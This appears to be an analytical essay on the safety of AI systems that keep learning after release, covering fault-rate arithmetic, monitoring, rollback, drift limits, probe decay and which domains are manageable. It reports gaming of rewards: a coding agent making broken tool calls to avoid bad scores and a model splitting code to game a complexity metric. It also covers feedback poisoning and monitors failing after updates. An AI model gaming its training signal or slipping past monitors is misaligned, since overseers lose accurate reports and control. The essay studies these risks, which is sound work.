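Suppose a checkpoint has served n requests without a visible fault. If the true chance of a fault is p per request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

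(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n. The RAND researchers used the same reasoning to calculate how far a fleet of cars would have to drive.

With the 400 million daily requests that Cursor reports and a two-hour update cycle, each Tab checkpoint serves about 33 million requests.

| Trial with no visible fault | Uses | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, all users, two hours | 33 million | 1 in 11 million |
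| Tab, 1% of users, two hours | 333,000 | 1 in 111,000 |
| A device used 1,000 times a month, one month | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |

A rate of 1 in 11 million would still allow 36 faults a day at Tab's volume, which is tolerable for bad code suggestions. The single device would need about 2,800 years to reach the same bound. If 10,000 devices shared the same weights, they could reach it in a little over three months, provided nobody updated them during that time. Devices that each learn separately can't pool their evidence this way, because a fault in one may not exist in the others.

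All of these bounds assume that somebody would notice a fault within the cycle. If only a share v of faults is noticed in time, the bound becomes 3 / (v × n). At 1% visibility, Tab's bound rises from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 111,000. For a security flaw that an attacker finds five months later, v is effectively zero, so 33 million requests without a complaint are no evidence that the flaw is absent.

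The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never type. The count restarts from zero with each new checkpoint, unless the developer has good reason to think the update left the fault rate unchanged.

### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring continues after general release, so it can catch faults that are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial. Monitoring exposed Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. But monitors can go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers tune monitors on the version they first release, so the monitors may raise false alarms about requests the system has since learned to handle and miss new kinds of failure.

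Chan suggests checks that don't depend on a fixed list of right answers. One is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws themselves change between 2025 and 2030. She notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to continually learning systems, and she expects they won't be enough on their own.

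Outsiders also have to monitor models without knowing when they have changed. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Rollback limits the damage once somebody notices a problem. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor would have produced about 14 more checkpoints in that time. If one update had caused the fault, engineers could repeatedly test the checkpoint in the middle of the remaining range and find it in about four tests. If the fault had built up gradually, they would have to decide how much useful learning to discard.

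Restoring old weights also does not undo the effects of the faulty model. Insecure code it wrote stays in customers' projects, and false memories stay in the database unless somebody deletes them. Conversations it influenced may still be in the training data, so the next update could bring back part of the problem.

### Evaluating behaviour over time

These checks mostly examine one version at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. They want to know what kinds of behaviour a system could develop, and which ones a particular copy is moving towards.

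Evaluators would let copies of the system learn for a long time from simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals they would pause the learning and run the usual tests. They would then use the records of how each copy changed to train a monitor that takes a copy's current state and next inputs and predicts how its behaviour will change.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 copies of a personal assistant through six simulated months, and 30 of them start to encourage users' delusions. The evaluators can then estimate the risk at about 3% and search those 30 histories for early signs. If no copy encourages delusions, the risk could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or 3,000 harmful assistants among a million users. That limit assumes the simulated users behave like real ones.

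Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways their proposal could fail. Learning may be chaotic, so that two nearly identical copies soon behave very differently and forecasts become useless beyond a short horizon. Or it may have several stable states, in which case every simulated copy might end up harmless while some rare sequence of conversations leads a real one to a harmful state that it doesn't leave. Simulations can't rule out this second danger, however many are run, although a single bad run would be enough to prove it exists.

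They recommend designing systems to avoid these problems. A system could stop learning once it reaches the point beyond which forecasts are unreliable, and a circuit-breaker could pause or reverse learning when behaviour becomes unpredictable. So far this is a research programme. The closest working example they cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single conversation.

### How many models, how often and how far

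Whether these checks are practical depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are, which Chan calls the parameters of the ecosystem. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, producing 720,000 checkpoints a day. If a safety test took one machine an hour, testing them all would require 30,000 machines running constantly. Composer's five-hour cycle needs about five tests a day.

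In her other scenario, half of the world's adults, or roughly three billion people, each have a learning assistant. No developer could test three billion sets of weights individually, however slowly they changed.

A developer could check many users' models together if the updates are small enough. In the design by Sui and colleagues, only eight numbers differ between users. If the developer limited each number to a fixed range, it could test all 256 combinations of highest and lowest values before release. This wouldn't guarantee good behaviour between those values, but it would cover the extremes for every user. A full private adapter has millions of weights, which is too many to test this way.

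### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring limits on updates, with an automatic re-test if a model drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested. The difficulty is deciding what to measure to detect that drift.

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its behavior changes, as GPT-6 Astra's tiny edit to a small model showed. Researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers a network produces while it processes a request. Earlier work had found that refusals in many models depend largely on one direction in these activations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training turned that direction in Mistral, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.74 after training on the new tasks alone and 0.72 after training with supplied answers. Despite these similar scores, one model obeyed 69.6% of harmful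 requests and the other 1.0%.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting only the weights or only the activations isn't enough, and constrains both. A developer can also limit changes in behaviour directly, as SafeAnchor does with its 5% tolerance. This kind of limit is the most meaningful, but it is only as precise as the test used to measure behaviour. If a model refuses 90% of 200 test requests, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, nearly half the 4.5-point tolerance. The limit also doesn't account for anything the test leaves out, such as whether the model was reasoning at the time.

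### Watching the model's internals

Tests of behaviour can sample only a few of the requests a model might receive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will instead be able to check whether the mechanisms that make a model refuse requests are still there. These checks might use so little computing power that developers could run them after every batch of updates, and they might reveal damage before it affects any answers.

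Kaplan's experiment gives this idea some support. In the model whose reasoning hid the effect of the harmful advice, readings of its internal state moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Someone watching those readings would have seen a change that the usual test missed.

But updates can also disable the monitor. Many internal monitors are probes, small classifiers trained to recognise something, such as a harmful request, from the model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models and tested the same probes again. Compressing the weights sharply reduced accuracy in only about 1% to 3% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about 14% of the probes unusable. Probes for private information were affected most.

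The damage is often repairable. Duan found that the information was usually still in the model but had shifted. Realigning the activations fixed all 111 stale cases he tried to repair, without new labelled examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read activations relative to a set of reference examples. In one model, their accuracy fell by an average of only 0.1 to 1.2 points after updates.

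Realignment helps less if the model has started to refuse through a different mechanism. In Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after the model had learned to copy the original model, but only 6% after training with supplied answers. The second model still refused nearly everything harmful, so its refusals must have depended mostly on something else. A monitor fixed on the old direction would have been measuring something that now had little effect on refusals.

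Nobody yet has a mature method for tracking a safety mechanism through a long series of updates, or a measure of internal drift that reliably predicts harmful behaviour. Outside evaluators usually can't even see the activations of commercial models.

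## What separates manageable domains from unmanageable ones?

Checking a system that keeps changing is expensive and still unreliable, so a developer needs a good reason to let one change. Behdin and colleagues at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute offered a reason at the ICML conference in 2026, arguing that a system should never stop learning if it gets trustworthy feedback in a world too complex to learn in advance.

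Their argument helps identify where continual learning would be useful, but not where it would be safe. A domain is manageable if somebody would notice a bad update before it did much harm, and could then reverse it. Cooling a building comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, while an agent with open access to the internet meets almost none of them. Several existing products fall in between.

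### The case for never stopping

The setting that Behdin and colleagues call "measurable deployment" requires a world too big for the system to master. Ride-matching in a city qualifies, because no system can prepare for every concert and rainstorm. Checkers is too small, because researchers solved the game in 2007 and a program that plays it perfectly has nothing left to learn.

Measurable deployment also requires an outcome the system can still measure after release, such as completed rides. If no fixed version is best in every situation, and the outcomes show where the current version falls short, a system that stops learning performs worse than it could.

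The paper lists four ways the world changes after a system is released. The system's own actions change it, as when Lyft sends a driver across town and leaves a neighbourhood short of cars. The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons, worn parts or new regulations. The goal can change, for example when a company decides to give safety more weight relative to speed. Eventually, the system also encounters something its training never covered, such as a "black swan", a rare and very damaging event that it may treat as impossible.

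Not all of these changes call for fast learning. A new goal comes from a person, who can usually wait for a tested release. A black swan event is hard to learn from because the first case may be the disaster. When the system itself causes the change, continual learning may be part of the problem, as with a video feed that narrows its users' tastes.

Behdin and colleagues give practitioners three questions to ask. Does the system keep getting feedback after release? Does it get worse if nobody intervenes? Is periodic retraining costly, slow or inadequate? They conclude that freezing the system wastes performance if all three answers are yes.

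None of the questions is about harm, though. The answers could all be yes for automated cars, because the fleet reports every completed trip, roads and traffic change, and testing a new version is slow. Untested updates to the cars would still be very dangerous.

### The rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the cost of freezing with a simulated pendulum, a rod on a hinge. An agent has to swing the rod upright and keep it there by choosing among seven levels of torque, or twisting force. At each step it receives:

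reward = −(θ² + 0.1 × ω² + 0.001 × a²)

Here θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω is its speed and a is the torque. A rod hanging straight down at rest scores about −9.9, while one balanced upright without any torque scores 0.

In the second version of the task, the hinge rusts. Friction changes the rod's acceleration by −b × ω, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and b grows roughly with the square of time. At a speed of 2, for example, friction reduces the acceleration by 0.2 when b is 0.1 and by 2 when b is 1. A push that used to get the rod to the top is then too weak.

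One agent kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved versions without further learning. On the clean hinge, the saved versions did as well as the learning agent once it had mastered the task. On the rusting hinge, they fell behind because they had never learned the stronger pushes, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

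This shows that a frozen policy can fail when the world changes, which few people would dispute. But the researchers didn't test how much of the gap would remain if they saved a version every 3,000 steps, or every 300. They also didn't test versions that had to pass a check before use. And a bad push did no damage in the simulation, so the experiment couldn't show whether continual learning made the system less safe.

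### Frozen, gated or ungated?

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed systems either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is their reply to the objection that a fixed system is safer because its developer can test it thoroughly.

This is a good argument against leaving a system frozen for years, but it doesn't show that ungated updates are better than frequent gated ones. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be legitimate learning, but object that people usually decide when to do it, even though the system might choose better times itself. That could matter on another planet, one of their examples, where people know too little to choose well, but much less for a coding assistant with engineers on call.

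A simple calculation shows how much a developer gives up by waiting for a test. Suppose a frozen system loses 10% of its usefulness over a year, at a steady pace. If the developer replaces it every T years, the average loss is half of what builds up between releases:

average loss = 10% × T / 2

| Release schedule | Average time since release | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 5% |
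| Monthly | 15 days | 0.4% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 0.1% |
| Every five hours | 2.5 hours | 0.003% |

Moving from yearly to weekly releases recovers nearly all of the lost usefulness. After that, ungated updates could add at most another 0.1%, and one bad update could easily cost more. (The calculation leaves out the time needed for training and testing, which would raise all four figures somewhat.)

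The result changes if conditions change faster. A system that lost half its usefulness in a day would be about 5% less useful on average, even with updates every five hours. Something like this may happen to a news feed on election night or to driver matching on New Year's Eve. Ungated updates are then worth considering if a bad one would do little harm.

The paper's practical advice is more cautious than its thesis. Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring safety constraints continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also note that Lyft ran extensive switchback tests before its global rollout.

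They also suggest that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) casts doubt on this, arguing that online updates guarantee only that an update procedure runs, not that a correction will generalise. For example, an assistant told not to email clients on Sundays may stop on Sundays but still email them on public holidays. The paper recommends preserving some capacity for correction even if this reduces performance, and compares this to a car's braking distance.

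Developers can also keep the weights frozen and let the system learn through memory. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a robot that stores its successful attempts and consults them later. According to the paper, updating weights during use can cause performance collapses that are hard to debug, because the robot's behaviour comes to depend on everything it has learned since release.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a similar approach with language-model agents, which receive feedback only after they finish a task. The weaker kind of feedback is like a customer confirming that a problem is solved. The stronger kind supplies the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as an expert reviewing a closed ticket might. The first experiment leaves out the noise in real feedback to test whether the agent can learn from either kind.

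### Eight conditions for containment

Whichever method a developer chooses, eight conditions make learning in operation easier to contain:

1. The feedback signal matches the user's interest.
2. Harm shows quickly.
3. The system gets enough use to reveal a fault.
4. People can undo its errors.
5. It can take only a limited range of actions.
6. A fault affects few people before somebody finds it.
7. Hostile users can't steer the updates.
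8. Updates are bounded and legible.

The list as a whole is a synthesis. Published work supports most of the conditions separately, but the third and sixth rest mainly on arithmetic.

### When is feedback good enough to learn from?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, who can gain confidence from experience without gaining skill. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools of thought, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust if the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

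Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true, so a system that learned from their accuracy would have had no errors to correct.

The match between signal and interest matters because training raises whatever the signal measures. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a coding model rewarded for simple code can learn to split it into artificially small functions, which improves the complexity score but not necessarily the code.

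Fast feedback matters because the longer a faulty version goes unnoticed, the more people use it and the harder it is to tell which of many updates was responsible. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker where feedback is late or missing. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which can get measurements of everything it does in an instrumented factory but only occasional feedback in a home.

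A rare fault shows up much sooner in a product with millions of uses an hour than in one with a few hundred a month, but heavier use doesn't reduce the number of people who suffer before the first report. If one victim in 100 notices the fault and complains, the first complaint will come, on average, from the hundredth victim, whether that takes an hour or a year. The busier product then harms people faster while its engineers respond. High volume is therefore most useful where each fault does little damage.

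### How far can the damage spread?

If people can undo an error, a developer can accept finding some faults after release. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues that changes to shared weights are hard to audit or reverse, and recommends putting each learned behaviour into a detachable module. An operator could then repair the model by removing the module, without retraining or restoring an old checkpoint, but couldn't undo actions the model had already taken, such as sending an email.

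Text is easier to delete than a change to weights, but deleting one note may not be enough. Suppose an agent in an accounts department records that Dana approved a supplier's invoice without a purchase order. A later summary turns this into a rule that the supplier never needs one, and the agent writes a script that follows the rule. The original note was true and harmless, and somebody who deletes it still has to find the summary and the script.

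*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) describes this general pattern, in which legitimate information becomes unsafe because the agent reuses it more widely than anyone intended. The paper points out that proving a repair is harder than proving an attack, because an attack has to succeed only once, while a repair has to address every place where the bad influence could return. Its review of 683 papers found little evidence that developers can repair everything derived from a bad memory, or that the repair holds once the agent starts learning again.

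Limits on a system's actions help even if its feedback is poor, since an assistant that can only suggest code can't delete a database. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, 10,000 agents that each took 500 actions a day would take about 40,000 irreversible ones.

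*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the release process to this risk, with stricter tests for agents that use high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that only read. Stricter tests delay useful improvements, which is a reason not to apply them everywhere.

The number of people exposed to a bad update depends on the product and on how its developer releases updates. A bad update to one building's cooling controller affects only that building, while one to a shared model can reach every user unless the developer first tries it on a few.

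### Who can steer the updates?

Ordinary users' mistakes tend to cancel out in a large sample, but an attacker's false feedback does not. Suppose a shared assistant has 10 million users and an attacker controls 1,000 accounts, which supply about 0.01% of all feedback. If those accounts all ask about one obscure medicine, and only 500 genuine users do the same, the attacker supplies two-thirds of the feedback on that medicine.

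*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour through this kind of poisoning or by accidentally losing its safety training. Filters and limits on new accounts may help against poisoning, but they do little about accidental loss, which needs no attacker. A cooling plant has a simpler defence, because the public has no way to give it feedback.

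The last condition, that updates be bounded and legible, comes from the LessWrong series introduced in Subramani's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Bounding updates reduces the range of behaviour that evaluators have to test. Legible updates let people see what the system has learned, and often from whom. Someone reading the accounts agent's notes could see that the rule about purchase orders went too far. If the agent had learned the same rule in its weights, people might not notice the problem until a payment was missing.

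### A rough measure of exposure

One calculation combines several of the conditions:

exposure = uses per hour × hours until detection × share of uses affected × harm per case

Engineers already measure service failures in a similar way. Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes how Google's reliability engineers first sorted risks into a grid by likelihood and impact. Most risks ended up in the same cell, "common" and "damaging", so the grid was little help in deciding which to fix first. The engineers switched to expected annual loss, which is the time needed to detect and repair a failure multiplied by the number of failures a year and the percentage of users affected.

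The table applies the exposure formula to three cases. The figures for Tab's volume and update cycle come from Cursor, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Poor code suggestion | Hidden security flaw in suggested code | Slow shift in viewers' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per hour | 16.7 million | 16.7 million | 417 million |
| Hours until detection | 2 | 3,650 (five months) | 4,380 (six months) |
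| Share affected | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Cases | About 33,000 | About 61,000 | About 18 billion |
| Harm per case | Five seconds of distraction | A possible break-in | One second of viewing the person later regrets |

The first column is based on 400 million requests a day and a two-hour update cycle. Five seconds for each of 33,000 cases comes to about 46 hours, spread over a very large number of programmers. The true total is probably lower, because Jain's figure for requests includes those where Tab shows nothing.

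The security flaw is a thousand times rarer than the poor suggestion but produces nearly twice as many cases, because nobody finds it for five months. This assumes the flaw survives every update in that period. An update might remove it by chance, but nothing in the feedback would make that more likely.

In the third column, 100 million people each watch 100 videos a day, and 1% of the recommendations push their tastes in a direction they wouldn't have chosen. At one second per case, the total is about five million hours. Hours are a poor unit here because the harm depends on how far each person has changed, and 10,000 small pushes to one viewer are worse than one push to each of 10,000 viewers. If the effect builds up gradually from zero, the average share affected will be lower than the final share.

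Brown warns against treating such figures as precise and recommends estimates that are probably right to within a factor of ten. The preference shift causes about 100,000 times as many lost hours as the poor suggestion, so even large errors in the assumptions wouldn't change which causes the greater loss.

Brown's formula also includes the number of failures a year, which matters for a system that changes often. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 updates a year. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the developer can expect nearly two faulty updates a year. With monthly releases and the same rate, it would expect one every 83 years. The real difference is smaller, because a monthly release contains more changes and is more likely to have a fault. But a developer that updates more often still needs better tests to keep the number of faults the same.

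The formula for exposure covers only the time before a fault is detected, but repair time also matters. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o after deciding to do so, and people kept using the faulty version in the meantime. No repair time, however long, can represent harm that can't be undone.

### Nine domains compared

The next table rates nine domains on the eight conditions. "Yes" means a condition mostly holds. For domains where systems don't yet learn while in use, the ratings describe what would probably happen if their weights changed during operation. All the ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

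| Domain | Signal fits interest | Harm shows quickly | Errors reversible | Enough use | Limited actions | Few people exposed | Hard to steer | Bounded and legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Code completion | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Coding agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
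| Private memory | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Legible only |
| Shared assistant updates | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Plant control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Diagnosis | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bounded only |
| Road vehicles | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| General agents with open internet access | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |

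Counting how many conditions a domain meets would be misleading, because some conditions can make up for the lack of others. Plant control produces too little data to reveal a rare fault, but a fixed controller can take over when the temperature rises, whatever the cause. A fault in code completion can reach many people at once, but each of them can ignore a bad suggestion.

A car has no comparable protection. Although it has only a few controls, using any of them can kill somebody within a second, and knowing the exact cause of a crash doesn't reverse it.

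Gating affects some of the ratings more than others. Testing a Composer checkpoint before release can help Cursor keep some faults from reaching users, but it can't make users' reactions a better guide to security. A developer that improves only its gate will still have trouble in domains with a poor signal.

### Where judgement divides

Whether recommenders are manageable depends on the harm in question. They meet the most important conditions if the concern is poor recommendations, which do little harm and soon show up in the clicks. They are harder to manage if the concern is what a feed does to people's tastes, because the click data may improve as the harm grows. Behdin and colleagues mention changing preferences as a reason to keep learning, while the European Commission treats the feedback loop behind those changes as a risk that TikTok has to reduce. Both can be right, because Behdin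 and colleagues are trying to predict what users will do and the Commission is trying to protect them.

Coding agents are becoming harder to classify as manageable or unmanageable as their tasks get longer. By the time the user judges the result, an agent may have changed hundreds of files and run commands outside the project. Version control can restore the files, but not a customer database that the agent deleted. An agent confined to a copy of the project would be much closer to code completion in manageability than one with access to the live system, even if both had the same weights and learned in the same way.

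Private memory is the least settled case. Each update is small and readable, and the harm it can do is limited because it affects only one person. But nearly every user of a product has the same memory design, so the same fault can arise separately for many people. If a design makes one assistant in 1,000 dangerously flattering, a product with 500 million users will have 500,000 such assistants. A developer that looked at any one of them would see a minor problem in a private conversation.

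What the system learns also matters. A person can check a note about their diet in a few seconds. Chen and colleagues are more concerned with stored information that gains authority, such as an observation that becomes an instruction and then permission to use a tool. A memory that affects only the assistant's wording belongs near the manageable end of the table, but one that determines which payments it makes does not.

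People on the business side tend to be more optimistic about professional work. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. It considers law, finance and healthcare operations close to ideal because the tasks are narrow, frequent and high-stakes. High stakes make improvement more valuable, but they also increase the harm in each case. Gradient Flow recognises this difficulty when it discusses updating a model's weights. It guesses that such updates will first take hold where volume is high and feedback is clear, and many legal and medical tasks have neither.

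A diagnostic system's ratings can depend heavily on its design. The ratings in the table are for a system that retrains its weights on local patients. A system that only adjusted its alert threshold within an approved range, like the hypothetical X-ray reader, would get a full "yes" for bounded and legible updates, though a single hospital would still struggle to confirm enough cases.

For machines that act in the physical world, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends running an update alongside the current version, or in a small trial, before giving it full authority. If the warning signs get worse, the operator should stop the learning, restore a checkpoint, narrow the conditions in which the machine may operate or bring in a person. A car can run an update alongside the current version and compare what the new version would have done with what the old one did. But this comparison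 can't show how other drivers would have responded, and the paper finds little direct evidence that such systems can safely re-certify themselves after each update.

General agents with open internet access most clearly fail the eight conditions, and freezing their weights would solve only part of the problem. If they learned through text memory, people could read the updates, but the agents would still take instructions from strangers' web pages, and an action such as publishing a file or moving money could have effects that nobody measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that verification gets harder as an agent becomes more autonomous and general and takes on more complex goals. These qualities also make a general agent useful, so restricting it enough to meet the conditions may leave it no longer very general.

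## Does success in one domain push the practice into others?

Code completion is a much safer place for a system to learn than the open internet, but a developer that succeeds with code completion may move towards the open internet. Cursor has already moved in that direction, from Tab, which suggests edits, to an agent that runs commands.

Competition, usage data, cheaper tools, customers' expectations and open models could all spread the practice to other domains. The evidence is fairly good for tools and open models, but thin for competition and expectations. Most of what has spread so far is memory and retraining that is tested before release, not weight changes that take effect without a check.

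### From suggesting edits to running commands

Jackson and colleagues say that live training worked so well for Tab that Cursor applied a similar approach to its agent, Composer. Tab also inspired the agent itself, according to Cursor's *Composer*. In August 2026 Cursor described its history as a move from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates".

This is the best documented case of success in one product leading to the same practice in another, but both products serve programmers in the same editor. Cursor also added checks as the stakes rose, since it describes tests before each Composer release and none for Tab. Even so, Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores. Tab's record couldn't have revealed that problem, because Tab doesn't run tools.

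Jackson and colleagues think live training also suits Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, because the data comes from the people the model will serve. But if Cursor trained a new checkpoint every five hours for each of 1,000 organisations, it would have to test nearly 5,000 checkpoints a day. Cursor didn't mention the plan when it later announced Grok 4.5 and its sale to SpaceX.

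### Do rivals have to match it?

Learning from use hasn't given any coding product an advantage so decisive that competitors must copy it or lose customers. Cursor's market share fell from 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why SpaceX is spending $60 billion to acquire AI coding startup Cursor* (2026), though Cursor published its results for Tab and Composer during those months. By May 2026, Anthropic had an estimated 50% of the market, with models that don't learn from their conversations with users.

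Cursor might have lost even more customers without live learning, and its annualised revenue still passed $2 billion in February 2026. But improvements of 2% or 3% are probably too small to force anyone to respond when a rival can release a much better model. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, as Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, but the price is also weak evidence of live learning's value because SpaceX got Cursor's users, staff and data too.

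The pressure would be greater if the gains accumulated. A product that improved by 2% every month would be 27% better after a year, but no company has published a series of results like that.

### What usage data is worth elsewhere

Cursor has a record of how people have used its product, which competitors can't buy the way they can buy chips. The company put trillions of tokens of this data into Grok 4.5, which it describes as its first model built for more than software engineering. The model's intended uses include finance and legal work.

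So data from programmers has helped train a product for other professions, but through one large training run rather than fast updates. The training data also included research papers and science problems, and Cursor hasn't reported how much the programmers' data improved the model's legal or financial work.

Live training also makes the advantage easier to lose. Cursor's method requires users' reactions to the current checkpoint, so a company whose users leave can't continue live training with its old records, though it can still use them for scheduled retraining.

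Confidentiality is another obstacle to moving data between products. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers the period in 2026 when Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal agent for SpaceX's AI unit. A law firm that worries about where its documents go may refuse to let an assistant learn from them at all.

### Tools that the next company can rent

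Cursor started from an open model and trained it with distributed systems supplied by the infrastructure company Fireworks, according to Sequoia Capital. Another company can now do the same without first training a large model of its own.

Trajectory, which retrains open models on customers' feedback, sells this kind of help. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists Harvey and Rogo among Trajectory's customers, which use its platform to bring models closer to the standard of experienced lawyers and financial analysts. Ronak Malde, one of Trajectory's founders, worked at Windsurf, another AI code editor, and then at Google DeepMind. So some of the expertise has moved from coding into law and finance, along with the tools.

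Trajectory's platform lets lawyers, doctors and other experts define what counts as a good answer. That may give a better feedback signal than users' approval, though it takes more work. Its founders say human involvement makes the platform safer than systems that improve themselves on their own. The practice that has spread here is retraining under supervision. Investors valued the company at $300 million, but that isn't evidence that the retrained models are better.

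The same caution applies to Gradient Flow's count of more than 20 startups. It is one observer's tally, and it includes any company whose main business is turning a system's experience into tested, lasting improvements. Those improvements could be stored memories, revised instructions or changes to the weights, so the count is weak evidence of how many companies update weights.

Noeri, a laboratory founded by two Stanford professors, is one of the better funded newcomers. It has raised $110 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). But Inc. Russia points out that Noeri hasn't disclosed its revenue, its number of paying customers or any independent comparison with other systems.

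### Open models and the developer's veto

A developer can stop others from retraining its model only if it keeps the weights private. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Moonshot didn't have to decide whether a coding agent should learn from its users.

Open models also let people run riskier experiments with few resources. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere needed one graphics chip and a few hours to have an open model edit its own weights, according to The Rio Times. In their preprint, they ask for a person to approve every model made this way, but nobody can enforce that on someone who has downloaded the weights. For now the difficulty of the task is a better safeguard, since three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

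Someone who downloads a model still needs users, a good feedback signal and a set of tests. Open weights therefore remove a barrier in every domain, but they don't make any domain easier to manage.

### Do customers expect products to learn?

Gradient Flow predicts that customers will eventually expect the maker of every serious AI product to explain how it gets better with use. This prediction is a guess and does not come from a survey.

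Some vendors already advertise systems that keep learning while in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes software from MVTec that adapts to changes in a factory's production. But changes in products and materials would give factories a reason to want this anyway, and nothing in the announcement suggests that MVTec or its customers got the idea from coding assistants or video feeds.

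The demand may instead come from frustration with frozen models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models when he set out his doubts in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He concluded that large companies had declined to reorganise their work around the models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, not because the companies were stuffy. If many industries have the same complaint, they could adopt continual learning at about the same time without copying one another.

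### The forecasts, checked in December 2026

According to Transformer, Patel called the missing ability a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution for several years. A summary of his video *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* gives 2032 as his date for AI that learns on the job as people do. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026.

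Douglas was wrong on the usual meaning of the term, because by December 2026 no large general model was publicly known to change its weights during use. Noeri described current models in November as frozen after training, although it has an interest in saying so. Douglas's defenders could point to better memory and to Cursor's five-hour cycle, and he never defined "satisfying". The laboratories may also have made unpublished progress.

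Amodei gave no date, so his view is harder to score. Another year without a public solution counts slightly against it. Patel's forecast looks good so far, but 18 months is too short to confirm a prediction about 2032.

Patel's view of the economic consequences has held up less well. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion the year before, according to The Indian Express. Its models don't learn from their users, but it kept replacing them with better ones, which suggests that frequent releases can make up for much of what a single model fails to learn. This doesn't refute Patel, because he was imagining that progress had stopped with the models of 2025.

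Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had similarly predicted that developers could get something indistinguishable from human learning simply by continuing to scale their systems. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. He told Transformer's readers that models could transform the economy without continual learning.

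### Text may be enough for most work

An employee's most useful knowledge is often a few pages of facts and habits that a model can read. Gradient Flow calls learning from such text the faster half of continual learning because it is comparatively cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. Even Noeri, which sells self-improving systems, mostly changes the instructions, the tools and the choice of model for each step. It changes weights only "where it pays off" and sends every change to a person for approval.

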